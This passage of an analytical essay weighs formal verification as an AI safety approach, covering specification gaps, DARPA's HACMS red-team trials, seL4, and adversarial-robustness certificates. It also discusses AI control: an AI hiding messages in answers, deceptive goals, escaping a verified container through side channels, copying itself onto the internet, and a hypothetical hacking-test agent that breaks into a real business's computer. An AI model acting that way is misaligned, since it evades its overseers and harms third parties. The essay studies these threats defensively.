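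A proof can also exist and still be out of reach. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The simplest rule is that a program must never perform one forbidden operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper has unlimited time, but every approval must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

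The proof uses programs that search for the solution to a puzzle and open the safe if they find one. Such a program is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. One of them searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for a number that is not the sum of two primes. Whether such a number exists is a famous open problem, so nobody can currently certify the program, although it is short and easy to read. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this kind could also recognise every computation that never stops, which Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

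Unsafe programs are easier to confirm, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see it open the safe. Pérez-Acle studies two other rules, that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that a program must eventually answer every request. For either rule, no gatekeeper can confirm every program that obeys it or every program that breaks it.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the time is up. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early is wrong.

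This limits how far Tegmark and Omohundro can rely on Gödel, even though real computers are finite. A program with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, and Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs of that size. With 100 bits, that would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Gatekeeping can still work despite the theorem, because a gatekeeper can reject safe programs. It needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must approve and nothing that is forbidden. The verifier in Guaranteed Safe AI works this way, rejecting even harmless outputs if they come without a proof. No method can decide every program, but some programs, such as insertion sort, have been proved correct.

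The theorem also doesn't show that hard cases are common. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status he could establish, running each one for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. The difficult programs are mostly those designed to defeat the checker. A hostile AI might well write such programs, but a gatekeeper that requires a proof would reject them.

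Most importantly for the streetlight worry, the theorem doesn't address whether people can specify harm. Pérez-Acle says that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". The specification is clear and one line long, and all the difficulty is in proving that programs meet it. The theorem therefore concerns the specification–implementation gap, and critics who think that the gravest risks fall into the world–specification gap can't cite it as evidence.

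People have misread a result like this before. Pérez-Acle builds on a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which argued that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, notes that many popular summaries took the paper to show that every complex AI system must have unintended consequences. If that were true, CSER adds, people would have to take resources away from both formal verification and AI safety.

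### Expensive or unknown

People often call a risk impossible to specify when specifying it would only be expensive. Mike Dodds separates the two in *Specifications Don't Exist*, published by Galois, a company that verifies software for clients. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it verifies GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). That would be absurdly expensive, but people have already verified another compiler, so they know roughly how to do it. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, humanity would be in trouble, because nobody can say in formal terms what a web browser is.

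Attempts to specify even the PDF file format have failed. The format has an official standard and a huge number of working programs, and Galois spent several years on a formal specification. But programs that open PDFs try to repair faulty files so that users won't blame them, and each does it differently. For many real files, nobody can say whether they are valid. Galois's specification doesn't match how real PDF readers behave or settle how they should behave.

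Dodds finds that useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple, with a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it. People agree on them, and they don't change much when the system does. Compilers and cryptographic libraries fit this description, but most systems don't. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Dodds expects people to verify every compiler quickly and then get stuck, because AI can't decide for them what other systems should do.

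Harm is hard to write as a specification. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, records a consensus that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill is more dangerous in the home of someone who needs care. A specification could forbid all spills, but to forbid only the ones that matter, it would have to describe the people who live in the home.

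The table sorts seven risks by what people can specify today.

| Risk | What people can specify | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in software | The program never misuses the computer's memory | Very little, as far as memory is concerned |
| Power-grid limits | Temperatures and loads stay within set bounds | How operators and the public will behave in a crisis |
| Pathogen design | A synthesis machine makes only approved sequences | Which sequences are harmless |
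| Manipulation | The AI gives the one correct answer or none | What counts as manipulation in a conversation |
| Deceptive goals | The AI's outputs stay within set limits | What the AI is trying to achieve |
| Concentration of power | Nobody trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power | How much power is too much, and who should decide |
| The decision to deploy | Nobody releases a system without a valid certificate | How much risk is acceptable |

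For the first two, the main obstacle is the effort required. Preventing memory errors now takes less effort because the programming language Rust checks for them automatically in its safe code. Pathogen design is in between, for the reasons given above. The other four need ideas that nobody has yet, although people can specify part of each.

To limit manipulation, Ammann suggests a way to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. A verifier checks that an answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it conveys at most one bit beyond the answer itself. This might work for a calculation, but a conversation almost never has only one correct reply. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could make a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another proposed assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than N bits, and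 limiting how often they use the system. But nobody knows what N is, and an AI could send extra information through the time it takes to reply.

An AI system with deceptive goals behaves well during testing and pursues something else later. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify that an AI follows this rule, people would need to read its beliefs reliably, which is difficult with black-box models. Guaranteed Safe AI avoids the problem by checking outputs, whatever the AI's goals are. An AI that wanted to destroy the power cable would still lose control of the cable before it overheated. People don't have to specify a danger if they can specify a barrier that it can't get around, but an AI that advises a government faces no such barrier.

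Proof could reduce or increase the concentration of power. Ammann points out that rivals who distrust each other could use proofs to confirm that nobody has exceeded an agreed limit on computing power. But Tegmark and Omohundro also describe chips that stop working without a steady supply of digital tokens, which would let whoever issues the tokens shut down every AI system that depends on them. A proof that this shutdown mechanism can't fail would give the issuer more power. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

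Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification used to decide on deployment to state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier might then show that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million a year. People would still have to decide whether that is low enough, especially if the people who would profit from the system are not the ones who would suffer from a disaster.

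None of these gaps has to be permanent. Dodds notes that compilers are easy to specify only because people spent half a century developing the tools to do it, and researchers are now trying to make specifications easier to write and check.

### Do the gravest risks resist specification?

The examples so far don't show that more serious risks are harder to specify, because both sides chose their examples to make a point. Dickson works through harmful DNA and misinformation in detail, then extends the conclusion to most or all of the AI threats that people worry about most. Ammann's list of suitable problems begins with electricity grids and supply chains. A fair test would start from a list of risks that someone else had ranked by severity, and neither Dickson nor Ammann attempts such a test.

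Grave risks are not always harder to specify than harmless things. Nobody can specify the PDF format, which poses no threat to humanity. An unauthorised nuclear launch would be among the worst events imaginable, yet a good part of the specification is simple: no missile should launch without a valid code. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code that guarded US missiles was "00000000". A lock that provably opened only for the right code would have met its specification throughout that time, so people still had to notice that the specification allowed a code that was easy to guess. Software security, the subject of the next section, may be another grave risk that can be specified.

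Still, the link probably doesn't come only from the choice of examples. Dickson observes that the most serious AI threats eventually involve people, who are the hardest part of the world to model. Also, once engineers can specify a danger, they can often design it out, and people stop thinking of it as a decisive risk. The remaining risks will then tend to be the ones that are hard to specify, even if there was no link to begin with. Those remaining risks matter most to a funder deciding what to pay for next.

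Hatfield-Dodds, in the comment on Ammann's post, complains that advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI talk about closed, well-understood systems when asked whether it is feasible, and about powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that narrow guarantees can reduce large risks. Whether they do depends on how many ways a disaster can happen. In Tegmark and Omohundro's terrorist plot, the attackers need a design, a machine to make the DNA and a way to spread the virus. If they can't do without the machine, a proof about it is enough to stop them, even if nobody can specify the rest of the plot. But if they can persuade a laboratory technician to make the virus by other means, they only have to change their plan.

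## Is computer security where the light and the danger coincide?

Computer security is the strongest counterexample to the third premise, that the decisive risks are among problems nobody knows how to specify. People can specify many of the flaws that let attackers into computers, and AI is making those flaws more dangerous. If much of the danger from AI depends on insecure software, people who prove things about software are working on a major source of that danger.

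One common kind of flaw lets a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Suppose a program keeps a message in a block of n bytes, numbered from 0 to n − 1. Whenever the program uses byte number i of that block, it should be true that

0 ≤ i < n.

This requirement is the same whoever the attackers are and whatever they want, so it avoids the difficulties Dickson raised about DNA and misinformation. In 2014, researchers found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, lacked one such check. The flaw, known as Heartbleed, let attackers steal secret keys without leaving a trace.

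*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes Heartbleed and several attacks on physical machines. In 2015, two researchers remotely took control of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a highway. They disabled the transmission, and the car slowed to a crawl. The demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

### Attackers with AI

Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take rare skill. Fisher and colleagues cite an IBM report on roughly 8,000 flaws disclosed in 2012. Just over 42% of them had a public exploit, an attack that anyone could copy. Many of the others were probably less dangerous only because few people were able and willing to write an exploit. If AI makes that work easy, attackers can use flaws that nobody bothered with before.

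At the end of 2025, Kathleen Fisher said in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that AI was already helping attackers at every level of skill, from beginners to governments, and letting them attack more targets at once. Fisher said that colleagues who were among the world's best at working out what an unfamiliar program does were shocked at how good AI tools had become at it. Fisher also compared the security of current software to a house with its doors and windows wide open. These are an expert's impressions, not measurements, but AI models have become much more capable since then.

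AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. Nora Ammann doubts that this is enough, because a tool that finds bugs is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that formally verified software could give defenders more than a marginal advantage and let them leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the difference could matter. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, any one of which is enough to break in, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of them in a year. The chance of a break-in is

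1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,

or about 63%. If the defenders fix 90 of the flaws, the chance falls to about 10%, which is a great improvement. Now suppose AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each flaw to 20%. With ten flaws left, the attacker gets in 89% of the time. Even a single remaining flaw gives the attacker a 20% chance.

Fixing most of the flaws therefore works well against weak attackers and badly against strong ones. To stop a strong attacker, defenders need to remove nearly every flaw. Testing can't show that they have done so, but a proof can, though only for the kinds of flaw that the specification rules out. Defenders can also improve their odds by building the system so that one flaw is not enough for an attack to succeed. The best-known test of formal verification against real attackers used both approaches.

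### The quadcopter and the helicopter

In 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), led by Fisher, to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. In the program's threat model, attackers had complete knowledge of each vehicle, including its design documents and source code, but no physical access. The program concentrated on remote attacks because someone who can break into one car over a network can break into thousands without visiting each one. The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

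The program first gave a "Red Team" of professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles. The team found serious weaknesses in all of them. It took over a small quadcopter in mid-flight and locked out the legitimate operator.

Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They proved three properties of the new system:

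- It never misuses memory.
- It discards every message that is malformed or that doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The last property rules out a trivial way of satisfying the others. A quadcopter that ignored all messages would be very hard to hijack, but it would be as useless as the empty-list sorting program. The guarantee covers only messages that arrive, because an enemy can still jam the radio signal.

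The Red Team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter, again with all the code and documents. It didn't get in.

The next test was harder and more realistic. Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so they added an unverified camera application that ran on the ordinary Linux operating system. It shared a computer with the verified code that handled communication with the ground, and a small verified program called seL4 kept the two apart. DARPA's researchers gave the Red Team full administrator rights on the Linux side, so this time it didn't have to break in. It attacked the quadcopter in flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter flew on normally.

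The team had no more success against a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, which engineers had set up in a similar way. A safety pilot on board noticed no difference in how it handled.

These results weaken the assumption in the calculation above that any one flaw is enough to break in. Linux had an unknown number of flaws, but none of them gave the Red Team a way to the flight controls. A proof about a small part of the system protected it from mistakes in a much larger part. Fisher and colleagues compare this to making an old building safe from earthquakes by giving it new foundations.

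In the last phase, the researchers added a verified monitor to guard against attackers on the inside. It overrides the helicopter's other software if the helicopter is about to leave a set area. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it came installed on a camera. The limit on where the helicopter can fly is easy to specify because it concerns only the helicopter's position. It doesn't prevent harm inside the area; a limit that did would have to describe the people and buildings there.

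The Red Team's failure is weaker evidence than the proofs about the properties the engineers specified, because a determined attacker might spend longer than six weeks and an AI system could try many approaches in parallel. But it is better evidence about anything the engineers forgot to specify. If they had overlooked an easy way in, a team with the source code would have had a good chance of finding it.

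Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project page from the group behind seL4, notes that in 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most impactful program, judged ten years on. Adoption has been slower than that praise might suggest. DARPA says the tools have reached parts of the US government as well as defence and commercial companies. But 13 years after the program began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* described a trial on a major military drone as still to come.

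### What a verified kernel costs

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It determines which programs may use which parts of memory and hardware, so an attacker who controls it usually controls everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers left out everything that could run outside the kernel.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years. Proving it correct took eleven more, and the team spent another nine person-years improving its proof tools. The kernel is fast enough for practical use. On a standard test of passing a message between programs, it took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel.

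The team first proved that the code does what its specification requires. It then proved that the kernel enforces access rights, and that engineers can configure it to stop separate partitions from interfering with each other. Finally, the team proved that the machine code has the same meaning as the source code. It therefore no longer had to trust the compiler, because a compiler error that changed the kernel's behaviour would make this last proof fail.

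The proof still assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Byron Cook of Amazon, the other guest on the podcast, explained that a proof about a program typically assumes a correct microprocessor. Engineers could verify the microprocessor too, but only by making assumptions about physics. Isolation also depends on configuration. The theorem shows that seL4 *can* keep partitions apart, so two partitions that an engineer has given access to the same memory are not isolated, even though the proof still holds.

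Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, accepts that the necessary proof depends on the attacker's access. If attackers can use only the digital channels the designers intended, a proof about the software is enough. If they can touch the machine, defenders need a model of the physical device, which Omohundro says goes beyond common practice today. An AI system that attacks over a network fits HACMS's threat model fairly well, because it can't open a computer's case unless it persuades or pays a person to do it.

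CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, took much less work, at three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that one sentence can define a correct compiler, as one whose machine code behaves as the source code allows, while a correct microkernel takes longer to describe. The second is that a compiler works in stages, and people can prove each stage correct separately.

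The streetlight effect can therefore occur within computer security too. A team that wants a result within three years has a reason to verify a compiler or a cryptographic library instead of a hospital's record system, even if the hospital is easier to attack. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying kernels, compilers, file systems and similar tools because engineers can use them to build other systems that stay secure under attack. By that standard, the easy targets are often also the important ones, but verifying a compiler won't fix other weaknesses, such as hospital staff sharing a password.

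A weaker property can also be worth proving if the proof takes little effort. Facebook built a tool that analyses every change to its apps, usually in less than ten minutes, and developers must deal with any problems it finds before submitting the change. It rules out only two kinds of error. In exchange, it can handle millions of lines of code, whereas the most demanding methods could handle about 100,000 when Fisher and colleagues were writing.

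### Where verified systems still fail

In 2011, the programming-language researcher John Regehr and colleagues reported that a tool that tests C compilers with randomly generated programs had found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. According to Fisher and colleagues, some of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which first reads the source code and had no proof at that time, and others were in its model of the hardware, which the proof took as an assumption.

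Regehr's team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in the part that the proof covered. That part includes the middle stages, where the compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. The team found errors in those stages in every other compiler they tested, so the CompCert result is unusually good evidence for formal verification. CompCert's developers later fixed the front end and verified it too.

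Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that have to act as one, such as several servers that hold copies of the same bank accounts. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, and traced them to false assumptions that the verified parts relied on. Some bugs crashed servers, some gave users wrong results, and some invalidated the systems' verified guarantees.

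MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, places these bugs where verified and unverified parts meet. The verified code relies on an ordinary operating system to send messages, and its developers may be wrong about how that system behaves. People may also run the verification tool incorrectly or write too weak a specification.

The notes give the example of whether a system guarantees that it will carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's app asks a bank to pay €100, the confirmation gets lost, and the app sends the request again. If the specification requires the bank to carry out each request at most once, the customer pays €100. If it requires only that the bank carry out every request it receives, a perfectly verified server can take €200.

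Both studies found that the proofs held where they applied and that the errors were elsewhere. Defenders can therefore concentrate their testing on a smaller area. MIT's notes recommend testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces, which means bombarding them with unusual inputs. Hatfield-Dodds has done research on such tools. But a clever attacker can also ignore the verified code and concentrate on what the proofs don't cover. Sixteen bugs in three systems is not many, but the earlier calculation shows that such a low number may be little help against an attacker who finds one flaw in five.

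Verified parts can also produce bugs when engineers combine them. In *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Hatfield-Dodds points out that many bugs come from interactions between features. For example, one feature of a car might lock the doors whenever the wheels are turning, while another unlocks them after a crash. Each feature can meet its own specification, but the two conflict if the car is still rolling after a crash. To catch this conflict, somebody has to specify what the whole car should do.

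Ammann's claim that HACMS showed how to eliminate "all exploitable bugs" therefore goes too far. Fisher and colleagues say that they address only coding mistakes, which are one aspect of security. The other weaknesses they list include poor passwords, users who misuse the system, faulty hardware, and side channels, which leak information through effects such as how long a calculation takes. An attacker who obtains an authorised operator's credentials can get into a system without exploiting a bug.

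### Who would secure the rest?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks heavy investment in verification and testing can make errors many times rarer, but at "orders-of-magnitude greater cost". The increase was a little smaller for the seL4 kernel, which took 6.5 times as much work to write and prove as to write alone, or eleven times counting the work on tools. But experts designed seL4 with a proof in mind, and most software has neither expert designers nor a design suited to proof.

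Linux, which runs much of the internet, shows how large the remaining task is. Its kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. At seL4's rate of eleven person-years for 10,000 lines, a proof would take 33,000 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. If 5,000 experts did nothing else, they would need almost seven years, while other programmers kept changing the code. That estimate is probably too low, since Fisher and colleagues found that verifying existing code is harder than developing code and proof together.

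AI could make most of this calculation obsolete. Bursuc and colleagues' results on small programs suggest that proofs are quickly becoming easy to produce. Specifications remain a problem, because nobody has written down everything that Linux should do, and a person can't carefully read a specification for 30 million lines of code. If AI writes parts of the specification too, a finished proof justifies only partial confidence. If weak specifications were as common for Linux's functions as in the sample that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, attackers would have thousands of places to look for flaws.

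Some properties don't need a separate specification for each function. "No program misuses memory" is the same requirement throughout Linux, and proving it would remove a whole class of attacks. Cook also describes a way to find more such properties. After each security incident, engineers can write down the property that would have prevented it and check all their code against it. For example, a company that once recorded passwords in a log file might require that no program ever write a password to a log. This method depends on an incident having happened, so it is less useful against attacks so serious that even the first must be prevented.

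The obvious alternative to proof is to have AI find and fix flaws in existing software. *patching all security relevant open source software* estimates what this would cost for the open-source programs the internet depends on. The median estimate is about $1.9 billion, but the range is $31 million to $168 billion, so the cost could be trivial for a large AI company or too high for any of them. It isn't clear who would pay. The essay also predicts that the plan would burden the programs' maintainers and achieve less than its supporters hope.

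Perhaps no one has enough reason to verify software. Fisher and colleagues note that society has generally not held software authors responsible for flaws in their code. If an attack forces a hospital to close its emergency room, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, not the company that wrote the faulty program. Companies therefore have a reason to release features first and fix security later. Making them liable might make verification a good investment.

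Whether spending on verified software diverts money from other risks depends partly on who else would pay for it. An AI safety funder who pays to secure software that banks and cloud companies would have secured anyway adds little and has less left for other risks. The same money could achieve more if spent on software that the market neglects. A funder might therefore do better to pay for a verified version of a widely used free program than for one that Amazon would verify for its own protection.

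### One layer among several

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, makes a more modest case for proof than Tegmark and Omohundro. Dougherty has given up on proving things about the AI itself. Recent work on proofs about small neural networks suggested that proofs about large ones would take far too many resources. Dougherty also thinks it is hopeless to wish for a specification of human values, because a powerful AI would exploit any mistake in it. Dougherty would rather verify the ordinary software that an AI would have to attack.

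AI control is the study of how to get useful work from AI systems that people can't trust. A researcher in the field once told Dougherty that their own survival plan relied heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant computer, and that they wanted somebody to make sure it wasn't broken. Dougherty thinks verification can contribute in this way, by checking the software that AI control depends on. People who restrict and monitor a dangerous AI run their monitors on computers, and the AI could undo all their work by taking over those computers.

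Dougherty compares the result to Swiss cheese. Each layer of defence has holes, and an attack succeeds only if it gets through a hole in every layer. Suppose verified software, a monitor and a team of human reviewers each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same AI model helped to write the specification, run the monitor and prepare the reviewers' reports, all three layers could miss the same attacks, and the figure could be much closer to one in ten.

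A proof makes one part of one layer very reliable. It doesn't protect against side channels or a bad specification. Dougherty expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could probably escape from a formally verified container through a side channel. The hope is that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs some time before it becomes that dangerous. During that period, people could use it to secure the power grid and other infrastructure much more thoroughly than would be worthwhile against human criminals. An AI that had copied itself onto the internet would then find it harder to seize anything important.

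Omohundro would rather close the world–specification gap than rely on several imperfect layers. Closing it would be better if anyone could do it. The HACMS helicopter is some evidence that layers can work in the meantime, since its designers expected the camera software to fail and made sure the failure wouldn't spread.

### Is this AI safety?

A commenter on Ammann's post agrees that better software security would be great and that AI might make it affordable, but objects that "it's not really an AI safety agenda". The commenter is almost certainly Hatfield-Dodds, because the comment refers to the first point of an earlier comment by Hatfield-Dodds. The commenter later concedes that security can be part of such an agenda. The objection applies Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about narrow guarantees to secure software, which people wanted long before anyone worried about AI.

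Other commenters replied that security matters for AI control and for preventing theft. Suppose a company builds an AI that does what its developers want, and plans to use it to reduce the danger from other AI systems. If a hostile government steals a copy and retrains it for other purposes, the company's work may achieve nothing. One commenter thought the leading companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state.

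Proof could help with part of this problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model's weights take up one terabyte and verified software limits the traffic leaving the company's servers to one gigabyte a day. A thief working over the network would need 1,000 days to copy the weights, even with help from a dishonest employee who can log in. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who could carry the disks out of the building.

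Ammann can also reply that Guaranteed Safe AI is partly a response to AI systems that could copy themselves out of a company's computers and spread like malicious software. Computer security is the main barrier to that threat, so Hatfield-Dodds's distinction between security and AI safety largely disappears in this case.

The concern about diverted effort remains important for other threats. An AI that manipulates its users does so through the chat window its developers provided, without having to break into anything. Better security may even make one danger worse. If a small group used AI to take over a country, verified software would protect the group's computers as well as anyone else's, and opponents would find it harder to interfere.

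A test of an AI system's hacking skills could involve both kinds of threat. A company might set up a network of practice computers and tell an AI agent to break into them. The company wants the network to have no connection to the outside world. Its engineers can state this requirement exactly: for every computer a inside the network and every address b outside it, the network's rules allow no path from a to b. The rules are finite, so a program can check the requirement before the test begins. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the check fails and nobody starts the test.

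Now suppose the company skips the check, and the agent reaches a computer that belongs to a real business. It finds customer records and other signs that the target isn't part of the exercise. A careful agent would stop instead of recklessly carrying on to finish its task. "Stop if the evidence suggests that this is real" is a reasonable instruction to a person, but nobody can turn it into a formal specification, because that would require defining exactly what counts as evidence and how much is enough.

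A defender of provable safety could say that a simple proof would have prevented the break-in, whatever the agent's character. A critic could reply that the open connection only revealed the agent's recklessness, which the company would have missed if the network had been sealed. The example supports both. The company should check the network, since the check takes little effort and protects real businesses. It should also test how the agent behaves when it has reason to think a target is real, which it can do with convincing fake businesses inside the sealed network. But customers will eventually want the agent to work on real computers, and then the company can no longer rely on a sealed network.

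## Have other fields followed their proofs away from their problems?

It is too early to tell whether provable AI safety has drawn researchers away from larger risks, but three older fields offer a comparison. Researchers in machine learning, cryptography and algorithmic fairness each replaced a vague goal with a definition precise enough to prove theorems about. In each field, critics later complained that researchers were focusing on the definition and neglecting the original goal.

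### A limit on changing pixels

In 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. A network that recognises a photograph of a cat may be 99% confident that a nearly identical photograph shows guacamole. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

To study defences, they had to decide which changes an attacker may make. Most of them set a limit, ε, on the size of the change. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the usual definition. A classifier F is robust at an image x if

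F(x′) = F(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a measure of distance, and one common choice is the largest change to any single pixel.

An invented classifier for images with three pixels shows how this works. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier computes the score 3a − 2b + c from the brightnesses a, b and c, and labels the image "7" if the score is positive and "1" otherwise. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) scores 0.5, so it is a 7. An attacker who changes every pixel by at most ε can lower the score by at most

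3ε + 2ε + ε = 6ε.

If ε is 0.05, the score stays at 0.2 or above. That calculation is a certificate that no attack within the limit can change the label, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can submit (0.1, 0.6, 0.8), which scores −0.1 and changes the label from 7 to 1.

Real networks have many layers, and an exact check can take far too long, so researchers use cautious approximations. One method passes a range of values through each layer, which is a sound overapproximation like the one for the power cable. Another, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label. The label can't change within a distance of

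(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of how often the two most common labels come up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, that distance is about 0.64. Because the estimates come from a sample, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, which doesn't help if the label was wrong to begin with. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything. Every image gets a certificate, much as the empty-list program met its specification for every list. They also point out that an image can get a certificate after an attacker has altered it, because similar images may all get the same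 wrong label.

### Who attacks like that?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences with essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers justified these rules by the need for security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and couldn't find a compelling one.

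Illegal streamers of boxing matches crop or refilm the picture, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle. A person could still read the digits, but half the time about six tries or fewer were enough to cause an error.

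Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to introduce the limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions mostly optimised the measure and didn't seem to help against other attacks. Researchers had a good reason to start with the toy problem, but many of them kept working on it after that reason had weakened.

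Goodfellow disagreed with parts of the paper. He thought small changes were still worth studying as basic research, and that the right balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers will be present.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a certificate can require a model to keep the same label after a small change that should alter it. In one of their images, changing 20 pixels makes a 3 look like a 5 to people, but overly robust models still label it 3.

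Researchers took a model with a proof that it labelled at least 87% of a set of test digits correctly, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4. They then used a computer program to alter 100 digits within that limit. The model gave the original label for 96 of them, which was consistent with the guarantee. But people saw many of the altered images as different digits, and by their judgment the model was right only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it was right 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be.

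A limit of 0.4 is generous, and a smaller one would give an attacker less room to redraw a digit. However, models trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 also did worse on the altered digits than a model with no defence. A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always matches human judgment is as hard as recognising the images perfectly, so closing the world–specification gap for this task would mean solving the original problem.

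Mangal and colleagues defend certificates despite these results. They argue that resisting tiny changes is a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails against a weak attacker will fail against a strong one. They also think certificates can end the cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. They prove that a model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within the limit. The proof assumes that changes within the limit never affect the true label, an assumption that Tramèr's altered digits violate. The theorem is useful when ε is small enough for the assumption to hold, but whoever picks ε has to judge that without a proof.

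### Thirteen thousand papers

Researchers, at least, did follow the definition. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many of the proposed defences, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda has continued it with an automatic classifier, which had found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The list covers attacks and defences of every kind, so it measures interest in the whole subject, not only in certificates.

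In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that his field had made very limited progress on one small problem in ten years, despite more than nine thousand papers. The best accuracy under attack on a standard set of images had levelled off. Carlini took a defence published that year at a leading security conference and changed one character in the code its authors had used to attack it. The model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

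That defence had no proof, so its failure supports Mangal and colleagues' case for certificates. The talk is better evidence that a field can work toward a measurable target for a decade without reaching it.

Companies were less interested than researchers. Mangal and colleagues concede that few people use certified defences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) says that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, so security teams have not made these defences a priority. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) adds that many threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a defence outside machine learning would work better.

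But the research did have some practical relevance. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) compared the six most studied kinds of attack with the way 271 practitioners used AI. It found that all six could happen in practice, although researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they usually get.

### What it did for language models

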